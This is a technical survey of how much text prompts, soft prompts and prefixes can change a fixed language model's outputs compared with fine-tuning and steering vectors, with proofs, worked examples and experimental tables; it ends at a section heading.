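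αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The third term depends on the content at j, so a prefix can, for example, make every position attend more to digits. Only the last term compares the content at i with the content at j, and a prefix can only scale this comparison. Fine-tuning can change H, and therefore which pairs of tokens match. If a model has never learned to attend to other copies of the current token, fine-tuning can teach it to, but it is much less clear that a prefix can.

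This analysis covers text and soft prompts that come before the input. If a prompt comes after the input, its deeper activations depend on the input, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes the prompt more powerful.

### More expressive than text, less than fine-tuning

To show that soft prompts can do more than text, Petrov and colleagues constructed a small transformer in which a single soft-prompt position determines the whole output. If the vocabulary has V tokens, numbered from 1, the soft prompt for the output Y₁, …, Y_N is the vector

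((Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V)

With a ten-token vocabulary, the soft prompt (0.3, 0, 0.7) makes the model write tokens 4, 1 and 8. One attention head copies the soft prompt to the current position, and another supplies the position's number. The MLP then selects the matching coordinate and converts it into a token. One soft-prompt position can so produce all 1,000 possible three-token outputs, whereas one text token can produce at most ten. In a second construction, one soft-prompt position sets the reply to every possible one-token input. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign replies to ten inputs, and one text token can select at most ten of them.

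These comparisons are between prompts of the same length. Three text tokens also have 1,000 combinations, and ten have 10¹⁰, so counting doesn't rule out a longer text prompt that has the same effect.

Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt for LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one soft-prompt position instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively. A single soft-prompt position can therefore make a trained model produce more completions than a single text token can, but the experiment doesn't show that the additional completions are useful.

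The hand-built models work like lookup tables, because the soft prompt contains all the answers and the model only reads them out. To see what a prefix can do when the model has to compute the answer, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits. They then tried to teach each transformer a task by training only a prefix, and compared this with training its weights.

| Model's original training | Task to teach | Accuracy from training a prefix | Accuracy from training weights |
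|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| Four tasks, mixed | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High |
| Four tasks, mixed | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks, mixed | Count how often each digit occurs | 0–1% | 92% |

The four tasks were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so before prefix-tuning the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. After prefix-tuning, a prefix could select any of them. The activations at the last input position formed a separate cluster for each prefix, whereas without a prefix they didn't indicate which task the model was about to do. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer probably works on all four tasks at once, and the prefix pushes the MLP towards one of the answers.

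A prefix could also combine two of the learned tasks, but it couldn't teach the model to count. The counting task replaces each digit with the number of times it appears, so 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. To do this, the model has to find the other copies of each digit. A transformer with two layers and two heads can do it perfectly, so the task isn't especially hard. A 12-position prefix scored 0%. LoRA, which trains a small, low-rank change to the weights, scored 92% with exactly as many trainable numbers, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

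Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes can bring out and combine a model's existing skills but can't teach it a completely new one. Their experiments don't fully support this conclusion, because the models were tiny and training's failure to find a suitable prefix doesn't show that none exists. Two years later, Petrov acknowledged in a doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), that the attention result did not rigorously prove the limits of prompting.

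Li and Liang ranked text, soft prompts and prefixes in 2021, before this theory was developed. They put text prompts at the bottom, soft prompts (vectors trained only at the input layer) above them, and full prefixes at the top. As evidence, they reported that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input vectors and let the model compute the deeper activations.

The ablation tests only the upper step of the ranking, because the lower one is true by definition. Even for the upper step, a drop in performance could mean that good input vectors exist but are harder to find by training. Li and Liang's results show that more expressive power doesn't always improve performance. A longer prefix can express more, but lengthening it helped only up to about 200 positions for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, after which performance fell slightly.

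### Models that a prompt can program

Several later proofs show that, for some models, we can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as we like by choosing the right prompt. Ordinary deep learning theory has similar results, called universal approximation, in which we choose the weights to suit the function, but here the weights stay fixed and we choose only the prompt.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for Lipschitz functions, whose outputs change by at most some constant L times as much as their inputs. The proof rounds every input and output to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and numbers them. A specially built transformer stores all of these functions in its weights, and the soft prompt encodes the number of the one to compute.

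To see how long such a prompt is, suppose each input is three vectors of two numbers, and we round each number to one of ten levels. There are then 10⁶ possible inputs and 10⁶ possible outputs, which gives (10⁶)^(10⁶) = 10^(6,000,000) functions. Each soft-prompt position also has two numbers, so it has 100 settings, and we need three million positions to give every function its own prompt. A smaller tolerance requires a finer grid, and therefore a larger model and a longer prompt.

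Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, removed the need to change the model when the tolerance changes. Despite the word "pretrained" in the title, they constructed the weights by hand. Their central result needs only one attention head, which looks up answers by similarity. Each prefix position has a key that marks a point and a value that gives the function's approximate output near that point. They restricted the inputs to a sphere, where a larger dot product always means a smaller distance.

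For example, suppose two prefix positions have the keys (0, 1) and (1, 0), with values 5 and 1, and the head multiplies dot products by 5 before exponentiating. The input (0, 1) gives the first key a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148 and the second a weight of 1, so the output is about 4.97. An input halfway between the keys gives 3. With enough keys and a large enough multiplier, the head can approximate any continuous function on the sphere.

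The proven upper bound on the prefix's length is enormous. For a tolerance ε and a sphere of dimension m ≥ 8, it grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²). With m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or more than 10¹¹³. A prefix of this length is always enough, but a much shorter one might be too. For functions of whole sequences, the construction also needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length, regardless of the tolerance.

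Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved universality for sequence functions with just one layer and one head, again by constructing a special model. This construction requires even longer prompts. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculated that it needs a prompt of more than 10^(10⁶⁴⁰) numbers to memorise two input–output pairs, each two tokens long, with vectors as large as those in the small language model BERT-base.

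Prompts can be much shorter if the target function is smooth. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses the prompt to make a specially built transformer emulate another neural network, which takes a shorter prompt than storing the function's values point by point. For a function of p variables with smoothness β (roughly the number of times it can be differentiated), the prompt length grows as (1/ε)^(p/(2β)), where ε is the error tolerance. With eight variables and a smoothness of 4, halving the tolerance only doubles the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (ICLR 2025) proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

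### Prompting a random network

All these proofs depend on choosing the weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that this isn't always necessary. Their network has one attention head and random, untrained weights. For any function in a broad class, there is almost surely a soft prompt that makes the network approximate it.

Their proof makes the network imitate a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Suppose we know a function's values y₁, …, yₙ at the points x₁, …, xₙ. The estimator predicts its value at a new point x by averaging the known values, giving xᵢ the weight exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), so that nearby points count more. Expanding the exponent gives

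−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The first term is the same for every known point, so it cancels when attention normalises the weights. The remaining terms are linear in x plus a constant, and so is the attention score between x and a fixed soft-prompt vector. We can therefore make the scores match for every x, and give the vector the value yᵢ, by solving a system of linear equations. With random weights, a solution almost surely exists as long as the network has at least two more dimensions than the input. Hsu and Lai then raise all the prompt's scores together until the input's attention to itself is negligible.

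The soft prompt has one position for each of the n known points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound falls as n^(−2α/(2α + D)), where α ≤ 1 measures the function's smoothness and D is the dimension of the set of inputs. With α = 1 and D = 2, this is n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many positions. The construction also needs larger vectors as n grows, which could put them far from the embedding of any real token.

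This is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Petrov and colleagues' 2023 conclusion, because an untrained network has no skills for a prompt to bring out. But the inputs are single vectors, not passages of text. The soft prompt also contains the function's values at every known point, so it supplies the information about the task, as in the hand-built lookup tables.

Training may also fail to find a good soft prompt for a random network, even if one exists. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix-tuning a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. But *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* (2025) reports that randomly initialised transformers could memorise finite datasets through prompt tuning. The results may differ because memorising a fixed list doesn't require generalising to new inputs.

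### Tasks that no soft prompt can teach

In the same paper as their universality proof, Wang and colleagues constructed a dataset that a single-layer model with one attention head cannot fit using a soft prompt of any length. The dataset has two examples, with inputs (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₀), and the model must produce a given output at the last token of each.

Both inputs end in x₀, so the last token has the same query in both. The soft prompt therefore contributes the same total weight and the same average value each time, as in the example with outputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each input needs this average value to lie in a particular set of directions to produce the right output, and Wang and colleagues choose the examples so that the two sets don't overlap. The MLP that follows could in principle compensate, so they also assume it doesn't map too many different activations to the required outputs.

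They tested this with three such datasets in a ten-dimensional model. Beyond a certain length, adding more soft-prompt positions didn't reduce the error. Either training the MLP or making a small LoRA update brought the error almost to zero. The theorem covers only exact outputs, but Meyer and colleagues later proved versions that allow several heads and approximate outputs.

For deeper models, Wang and colleagues have a weaker result. If no layer's attention or MLP block can magnify differences between its inputs, the whole transformer is invertible, so no soft prompt can make it produce the same output vectors for two different inputs. However, different output vectors can still lead to the same token. The condition also fails once the soft prompt's vectors are large enough. When Wang and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, its vectors kept getting larger until the training loss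 stopped falling, which suggests that large vectors are useful in practice.

### How much a prompt can hold

Meyer and colleagues proved limits for any transformer, whatever its depth, including those that attend only to earlier tokens, as language models do. They assume that the vectors have length at most r, and that a change in the input changes the output by at most L times as much. Then two prompts that are close enough give outputs within a tolerance ε of each other. So for a given prompt length, a finite set of prompts is enough to match the output of every prompt to within ε, and we can compare the size of that set with the number of possible lists of outputs.

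Suppose a prompt with P positions has to fix the outputs for k inputs of m tokens each, and each vector has d dimensions. In Meyer and colleagues' proof, there are at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dP) prompts worth distinguishing and at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) lists of outputs. For example, let r = 30, L = 1,000 and ε = 1. Then 100 positions give at most 90,000^(100d) ≈ 10^(495d) prompts, while 60 inputs of ten tokens have at least 10^(600d) lists of outputs, so the prompts can produce almost none of these lists. With these numbers, the limit is about 50 inputs, and doubling the prompt's length doubles it.

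The limit applies to arbitrary lists of outputs, most of which are effectively random. A short prompt can still control the replies to an unlimited number of inputs if those replies follow a rule the model can already apply, such as answering in French.

The paper's second theorem gives a limit that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. The limit takes effect only at roughly (2Lr)^d inputs or more, ignoring an unspecified constant. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so even if Lr were only 1, the threshold would be about 2⁷⁶⁸, or 10²³¹. The limit is therefore very unlikely to explain why existing models have trouble with prompts of a few hundred thousand tokens, although the paper presents it as a formal explanation of why language models do worse with very long contexts.

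### Why the two groups of results are compatible

Most of the universality theorems show only that there is some model a prompt can program. It is easy to construct a model that prompts can't program, as Petrov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a model has no residual connections and one of its MLPs multiplies everything by zero, the input is lost and no prefix can recover it.

Hsu and Lai's theorem covers almost every random one-layer network, but it is compatible with Wang and colleagues' dataset because the two use different kinds of input. Each input in the theorem is a single vector, so different inputs have different queries and can attend to different parts of the soft prompt. Wang and colleagues' inputs differ only in an earlier token, so the query that reads the soft prompt is the same for both. A second layer could remove this obstacle, because the first layer can copy information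 about the earlier token into the last token's activation, which the second layer uses to compute its query.

Petrov gives the same explanation for why the 2023 and 2024 papers are consistent. The 2023 paper showed that a prefix can't change how content tokens attend to one another within a layer, and the 2024 paper uses only the content tokens' attention to the prefix.

The memory limits depend on the vectors and L being bounded, whereas the universality proofs let both grow. Petrov notes that the transformer constructions rely on scaling inputs to any size, which the normalisation layers in real models make difficult. The constructions also don't account for rounding.

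### What this means for trained language models

These theorems don't establish whether a prefix can make a large trained model compute any function. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent ever produces a universal model, and whether models trained on internet text are universal. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, adds that an approximation guarantee doesn't imply that the prefix can be learned in practice.

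Some evidence also contradicts the claim that prompts can't teach new skills. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model would fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many example translations in its prompt. The thesis describes later experiments on Kalamang, a language with only one published grammar book. With parts of that book in the prompt, large commercial models translated nearly as well as people. Further work found that the models mainly used the book's example translations, not its explanations of grammar. Some Kalamang may have been in the training data, but the result still suggests the prediction was too pessimistic.

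*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) offers an account that doesn't depend on the details of attention. It treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with beliefs about what kinds of text are likely and updates them on what it reads. A prompt is then evidence, and it can make the model behave as if it had been trained for a task only if some evidence would lead to the right beliefs. For other tasks, we have to change the weights.

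For example, suppose a model has learned to predict coin flips, where each sequence comes from a single coin and every bias is equally likely. A prompt of 900 heads and 100 tails makes it predict heads about 90% of the time, which is right for a coin with that bias. Now suppose a new task has two equally common kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and goes to 82% after seeing one head. The model starts at 50% only if its prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails, and after one more head it then predicts heads at most 67% of the time. So no prompt made of flips gives the ideal predictions. A soft prompt might still give them, because it doesn't have to correspond to any sequence of flips and this argument therefore doesn't rule it out.

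## How far can text alone move a fixed model?

A few well-chosen tokens can often make even a very unlikely next token the most likely one. But for any model, there are long answers that no short prompt can produce. These results concern outputs rather than activations. The test is whether some text makes the model write a given answer, or makes that answer probable enough. This is weaker than functional equivalence because it ignores how the model distributes the remaining probability over other answers.

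### What a few tokens can reach

For a model that always picks its most likely token, the reachable output set of a text x for k tokens contains everything the model can write after x when we put a prompt of at most k tokens in front. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took this definition from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs guide a system. They call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and target outputs if at most a fraction ε of the targets cannot be reached with a prompt of at most k tokens. The prompt can differ for each text.

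There is a proven limit on how far a prompt can move the output of a single attention layer. To make a head's output point in a particular direction, the prompt has to cancel any part of x's contribution that is at right angles to that direction, and each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount.

For example, suppose the tokens of x have a total weight of 10 before normalising, and the head outputs (3, 4) without a prompt. We want it to output (2, 0). The text contributes 10 × 4 = 40 to the second coordinate, which the prompt must cancel. If each prompt token has a weight of at most 2 and a value of length at most 5, each can cancel at most 2 × 5 = 10, so the prompt needs at least four tokens. Four might not be enough, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition.

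In general, the target is out of reach if the unwanted part of the original output is longer than kγ, where

γ = e^α σM / g

Here g is the total weight of x's tokens, M is the maximum allowed length of a prompt vector, σ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector, and α is an upper bound on the attention score of a prompt token. In the example, e^α = 2, σM = 5 and g = 10, so γ = 1 and the unwanted part has length 4.

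The bound is probably loose in real models, because e^α grows quickly. If α is 10, the theorem allows each prompt token a weight of about 22,000. The proof uses only the lengths of the prompt vectors, so the bound applies equally to text and to soft prompts whose vectors have the same lengths.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b produce a single target token next. For most prompt lengths they used greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

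The first test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, with the actual next token as the target. Prompts got every model to predict the target at least 97% of the time. The second test used 25 passages and targeted each of the 75 tokens that the model thought most likely to come next. Prompts succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, prompts succeeded only 46% of the time in Falcon-7b.

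Surprisingly, among the targets that prompts reached in the last test, tokens that were originally unlikely needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. Sometimes four prompt tokens or fewer were enough to move a token from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Falcon's reported vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts but only 65,536 possible next tokens, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the 54% of targets that the search missed. Either something in the model prevents those tokens from ever ranking first, or the search overlooked prompts that work. We can't tell which from the experiment, so its percentages are only lower bounds on what is reachable. They were also measured on models from 2023 and may be quite different for current ones.

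Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had argued slightly earlier, in *Taming AI Bots*, that a well-trained chatbot is controllable if we consider only "meaningful" sentences, defined as those that someone could have assembled from text on the internet. Their argument depends on a postulate about how well-trained models map meanings to one another. They also prove that a model is controllable if, with the rest of the context fixed, each token the user could add leads to a different next token. LLaMA-7B doesn't meet this very strong condition. When Petrov and colleagues tried all 32,000 one-token prompts, many gave the same completion.

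### Fewer prompts than answers

When the target is longer than the prompt, there are more possible targets than prompts, so some targets can't be produced by any prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a finite list of queries, each with a right answer, and requires one prompt to work for the whole list. It measures success by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, averaged over the queries.

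Suppose a task has one query, and we want the model to give the right answer with probability at least one half. Each prompt can do this for at most two possible answers, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹¹ prompts of up to 100 tokens and about 10¹⁰²² answers of 200 tokens. So these prompts can make the model give at most about one in 10⁵¹⁰ of the answers with probability at least one half.

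This holds for every model, whatever its weights. But nearly all the answers are gibberish, and the argument doesn't identify any useful answer that is out of reach.

Counting is more informative when one prompt has to control many replies. A 20-token prompt carries about 340 bits, at about 17 bits per token, so with greedy decoding, prompts of that length can't produce every possible list of answers to 340 yes-or-no questions. A steering vector for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision. Counting therefore allows such vectors to select among far more lists, but it doesn't show that they can, because many different vectors may have the same effect.

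Yu and colleagues also studied whether a prompt that works on a sample of queries will work on new ones. Let L be the greatest length allowed for the prompt, T the size of the vocabulary and N the number of sampled queries, and count a query as a success if its loss is below some threshold. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on the sample differs from the success rate on all queries by at most

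(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of that length. For ten-token prompts with the vocabulary above, we need about 100,000 queries to be 95% sure that the gap is at most 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound has to cover even the prompt that overfits the most.

In the worst case, a prompt can severely overfit the sampled queries. It is possible to construct models for which a 37-token prompt can succeed on all 100 sampled queries but on fewer than 10% of queries overall. So if a prompt and a steering vector agree on a few test inputs, that is limited evidence that they agree elsewhere, especially if someone searched for the prompt using those inputs.

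### Long answers and long prompts

Yu and colleagues' other limits depend on how attention spreads out as the text gets longer. They prove that there are two queries for which no transformer of the kind they study can be prompted to give every possible pair of answers.

The two queries have the same length. Both required answers are the same very long passage followed by one last token, "1" for the first query and "2" for the second. Each prompt can make only finitely many pairs of answers probable, and there are finitely many short prompts, so we can choose a passage for which every short prompt fails. The prompt must therefore be long, and the passage is long too, so the query is a tiny part of the context when the model reaches the last token. Swapping one query for the other then hardly changes the output.

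If the model gives "1" a probability of p in both cases, it can give "2" a probability of at most 1 − p, so the geometric mean of these two probabilities is at most 50%. The theorem requires 55%, which leaves a margin for the small remaining difference between the cases. Yu and colleagues state the result for prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the answer's length, but their proof doesn't use this restriction.

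The result holds only if answers can be unlimited in length. For any maximum length, there is a transformer that can be prompted to give any set of answers up to that length, as long as neither query is a prefix of the other. The transformer stores every possible set, and the prompt selects which one it uses.

Similar reasoning limits both short and long prompts. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token tends to zero. If the prompt is long enough compared with the query and answer, the model responds almost identically to all queries with the same length and last token. If four such queries need different answers, the geometric mean of the right answers' probabilities can't be much more than a quarter. Yu and colleagues show that some specially built models avoid both problems when the prompt's length is proportional to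 the answer's, but they don't show that all models do.

It is hard to know when either limit begins to matter. Attention scores in a given model are bounded. If they lie between −10 and 10, one token can have up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight of another, so a 100-token prompt could still hold half of a head's attention after 49 billion tokens of other text. The proofs allow for ratios like this, so they may guarantee an effect only at lengths far beyond any context window. The limit on long prompts has the same weakness, because a short query could also outweigh a very long prompt.

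The average loss can also hide a prompt's most important effects. Suppose we ask a model to answer in French. Without the prompt, the first French word might have a probability of one in 22,000, but once that word is written, the rest of the French answer might be as likely as it is with the prompt. Removing the prompt then adds about 10 to the total loss on that answer. Over 10,000 tokens, that is only 0.001 per token, even though the prompt determined the language of the whole answer.

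Yu and colleagues tested their predictions on 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The short prompt was an instruction to give a strict proof, step by step. The medium prompt was a hint made by condensing the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

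| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short instruction didn't change how many problems the models solved, though it tended to push the first mistake later in the answer. The long prompt did worse than the single hint, partly because the models sometimes followed a hint meant for another problem.

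These results are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it. The medium prompt helped because it contained part of the solution, and the experiment didn't test a hint-free prompt of the same length. The long prompt also did much better than no prompt, so the models could still use the query to find the relevant hint. In the limit the theorem describes, they would have given nearly the same answer to every similar query.

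### Why prompting can still be Turing complete

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing complete by constructing a transformer that runs whatever program the prompt contains.

The transformer has a vocabulary of 23 tokens. The programs work on two tapes of zeros and ones, with instructions to move left or right, write a digit, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit. Most instructions are one token, but a jump needs several because the number of plus or minus signs gives its distance. Jumping three instructions ahead, for example, takes three plus signs.

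The transformer writes out each step as it runs the program, and can attend to this record to work out the current state of both tapes. When it reaches the halt instruction, it writes the answer between two markers. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs on the order of t log t tokens.

A single prompt works for inputs of any length, so it can't list the answers. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' theorem, since a short program can store two answers and print the right one for each query.

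Yu and colleagues reply that the settings differ because the Turing completeness proof uses a specially constructed transformer. This can't be the whole explanation, since their theorem covers every choice of weights. The more important difference is the type of attention. Their transformer uses softmax attention with bounded scores, so the influence of any one token fades as the text grows. The Turing-complete transformer uses "hardmax" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, however small the margin. In a text of n tokens, that margin can be on the order of 1/n⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵ for 1,000 tokens. Softmax would divide its attention almost equally between two tokens with scores that close.

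The Turing-complete transformer also uses exact arithmetic, or at least precision that increases with the length of the computation. Its normalisation step can turn any difference between two numbers, however small, into a 1. It writes out its working before it answers, whereas Yu and colleagues require the model to begin the answer immediately. These differences don't make either proof wrong, but neither proof describes a trained language model very closely.

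### Prompting a predictor of coin flips

Genewein and colleagues studied a case simple enough that they could compare a network with the best possible predictor. They trained small networks on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly at random, then tried to adapt them to two new tasks. In the first, every sequence came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In the second, half the sequences came from that coin and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time.

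As in the earlier example with two kinds of coin, no prompt made of flips can give the ideal predictions for the mixture. The reason is the shape of the predictor's beliefs. After h heads and t tails, the ideal predictor for random coins gives a bias of θ a probability density proportional to

θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ

This curve never has more than one peak, and more flips narrow the peak. The mixture requires beliefs with peaks at 20% and 80% and nothing in between.

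The single coin is different because a long enough prompt can make the predictor almost certain of the coin's bias. But a short prompt leaves the predictor too easily swayed by later flips. After three tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of exactly 20%, but if the next flip is heads, this rises to 33%.

Genewein and colleagues tried every text prompt of six coin flips, and none gave the best possible performance on the single coin. A soft prompt of six positions achieved it, as did most ways of training the weights. On the mixture, no kind of prompt reached the optimum, although the soft prompt improved the predictions. Even 25 positions weren't enough. Training all the weights reached the optimum in both a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of sequence model), as did LoRA in the transformer.

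The Bayesian argument doesn't cover soft prompts. One soft prompt brought an untrained transformer fairly close to the best mixture predictor, but only on sequences about as long as those the prompt was trained on.

There are also exceptions for text. If a predictor has seen only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor that can be prompted into any computable mixture of coins, because it treats the prompt as a program specifying the mixture. They call this construction artificial, but an ordinary language model can do something a little like it, because a prompt can state that the coin has a bias of either 20% or 80%. The coin network can't receive that information because its only tokens are heads and tails.

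### Searching for a prompt

Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it may be very hard. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete if its length is at most polynomial in the length of the answer. We can check a proposed prompt quickly, but a fast method for deciding every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

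Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a search for a prompt. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. Yu and colleagues build a transformer with a token for each letter. A letter counts as true if its token appears often enough in the prompt, which an attention head measures by averaging over the prompt. The required answer has one token for each condition, and the model gives that token a high probability only if the prompt satisfies the condition. So, apart from two cases that are easy to check separately, a prompt that produces the whole answer exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

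The problem is NP-complete even with a single query and answer and greedy decoding. But this is a worst-case result, and the proof uses a transformer built specially for each puzzle, so it doesn't show that finding prompts is hard for any particular trained model. Bhargava and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is often easy when the target is one likely token.

Failing to find a prompt is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²¹ of Falcon's ten-token prompts, and practical searches test vastly fewer. Mishra and colleagues failed to reproduce steered responses with GEPA in brief trials, but this gives little reason to think that no other prompt would have worked. A successful search does prove that a suitable prompt exists for that input and target.

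A failed search is conclusive if it covers every possibility, as with the six-flip prompts, or if there is a separate proof, such as the counting argument. Otherwise, researchers could test the search on targets they know a prompt can reach. They could write a prompt, record the model's reply, and check whether the search finds any prompt that produces it. If the search often fails on these targets, its failure to match a steering vector is very weak evidence that no prompt can match it.

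## How closely can steering copy the effect of a prompt?

Steering can copy a prompt exactly if it makes a different change at every token and layer. But finding those changes requires running the prompt, and they are correct only for the text they were computed on. A practical method has to replace them with something simpler that also works on new text, and how closely the replacement copies the prompt varies from prompt to prompt. Plain steering vectors copy many prompts badly, although methods trained to imitate a prompt now score about as well as the prompt on some benchmarks. The exact result is about state equivalence, while most experiments test behavioural equivalence.

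### Writing a prompt as a change in activations

Heyman and Vandeputte run the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtract the activations, which gives the prompt's total effect up to each layer. Adding that effect back at a single layer usually isn't enough to copy the whole run, because the next layer would also attend to the prompt if it were present. They therefore also define a local effect, the part that one layer adds by attending to the steering prompt. If we add the local effect at every layer in turn, each layer gets the same input as it would with the prompt, and the model gives the same probabilities at the end.

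Layers where the prompt has a broad local effect alternate with layers where it affects almost nothing except the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a strong local effect or the one after it. A single vector may work best there because the prompt has already had most of its effect by that point.

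### Turning a prompt into weights

The effect of a prompt can also be written as a change in the model's weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result that Dherin and colleagues proved earlier for a single layer.

Let a be the output of the attention step at some token without an instruction, and a + δ the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a matrix W. To make the MLP treat a as if it were a + δ, we replace W with

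W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². This equals W(a + δ), so the MLP does exactly what it would have done with the instruction. The attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the residual stream, so we have to add δ there as well. We can do this by adding δ to the MLP's bias, the constant it adds at the end.

For example, suppose W is the single row (1, 3), a is (2, 0) and δ is (1, 1). Without the instruction, the output is 2. With it, the input becomes a + δ = (3, 1) and the output is 1×3 + 3×1 = 6. The formula adds 4 × (2, 0)/4 = (2, 0) to W, and the new row (3, 3) also turns (2, 0) into 6. But for a token with a = (0, 2), the new row leaves the output at 6, whereas adding the same δ would raise it to 10.

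Each token therefore needs its own correction. To get something reusable, Mazzawi and colleagues look for one vector and one matrix that come as close as possible to the right corrections over a set of examples. The best vector is the average of the δs. The best matrix M minimises

Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

and when Z = Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ is invertible, the only solution is M = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)Z⁻¹. In the example, M = (2, 2) is exactly right for both tokens. But suppose there is a third token with a = (2, 2) that also needs an increase of 4. This matrix would give it 8. The best compromise for all three is M = (4/3, 4/3), which gives increases of about 2.7, 2.7 and 5.3, so now none of them is right.

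This derivation gives a reason to use the difference-of-means recipe, since no other constant vector has a smaller squared error, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model. They corrected one layer at a time, comparing the original model when given the instruction with the altered model when not given it.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with altered weights instead |
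|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Look up one of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. On a task of rewriting toxic sentences, the altered weights cut the share of toxic sentences from 90.5% to 6.2%, slightly better than the instruction's 6.7%. But the rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference answers, scoring 62 against the instruction's 68.

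The altered model does about as well as prompting on translation, but on capitals it loses about two fifths of its correct answers. Mazzawi and colleagues describe both results as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair only for translation. For the invented entries, accuracy was perfect with up to four entries and fell as the list grew. It fell much further when the question was phrased differently from the examples used to calculate the correction. A prompt containing the list is less sensitive to phrasing, because the model can read the question and then find the right entry.

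These corrections are also more flexible than a plain steering vector, because a matrix can have a different effect on each token.

### What one constant vector misses

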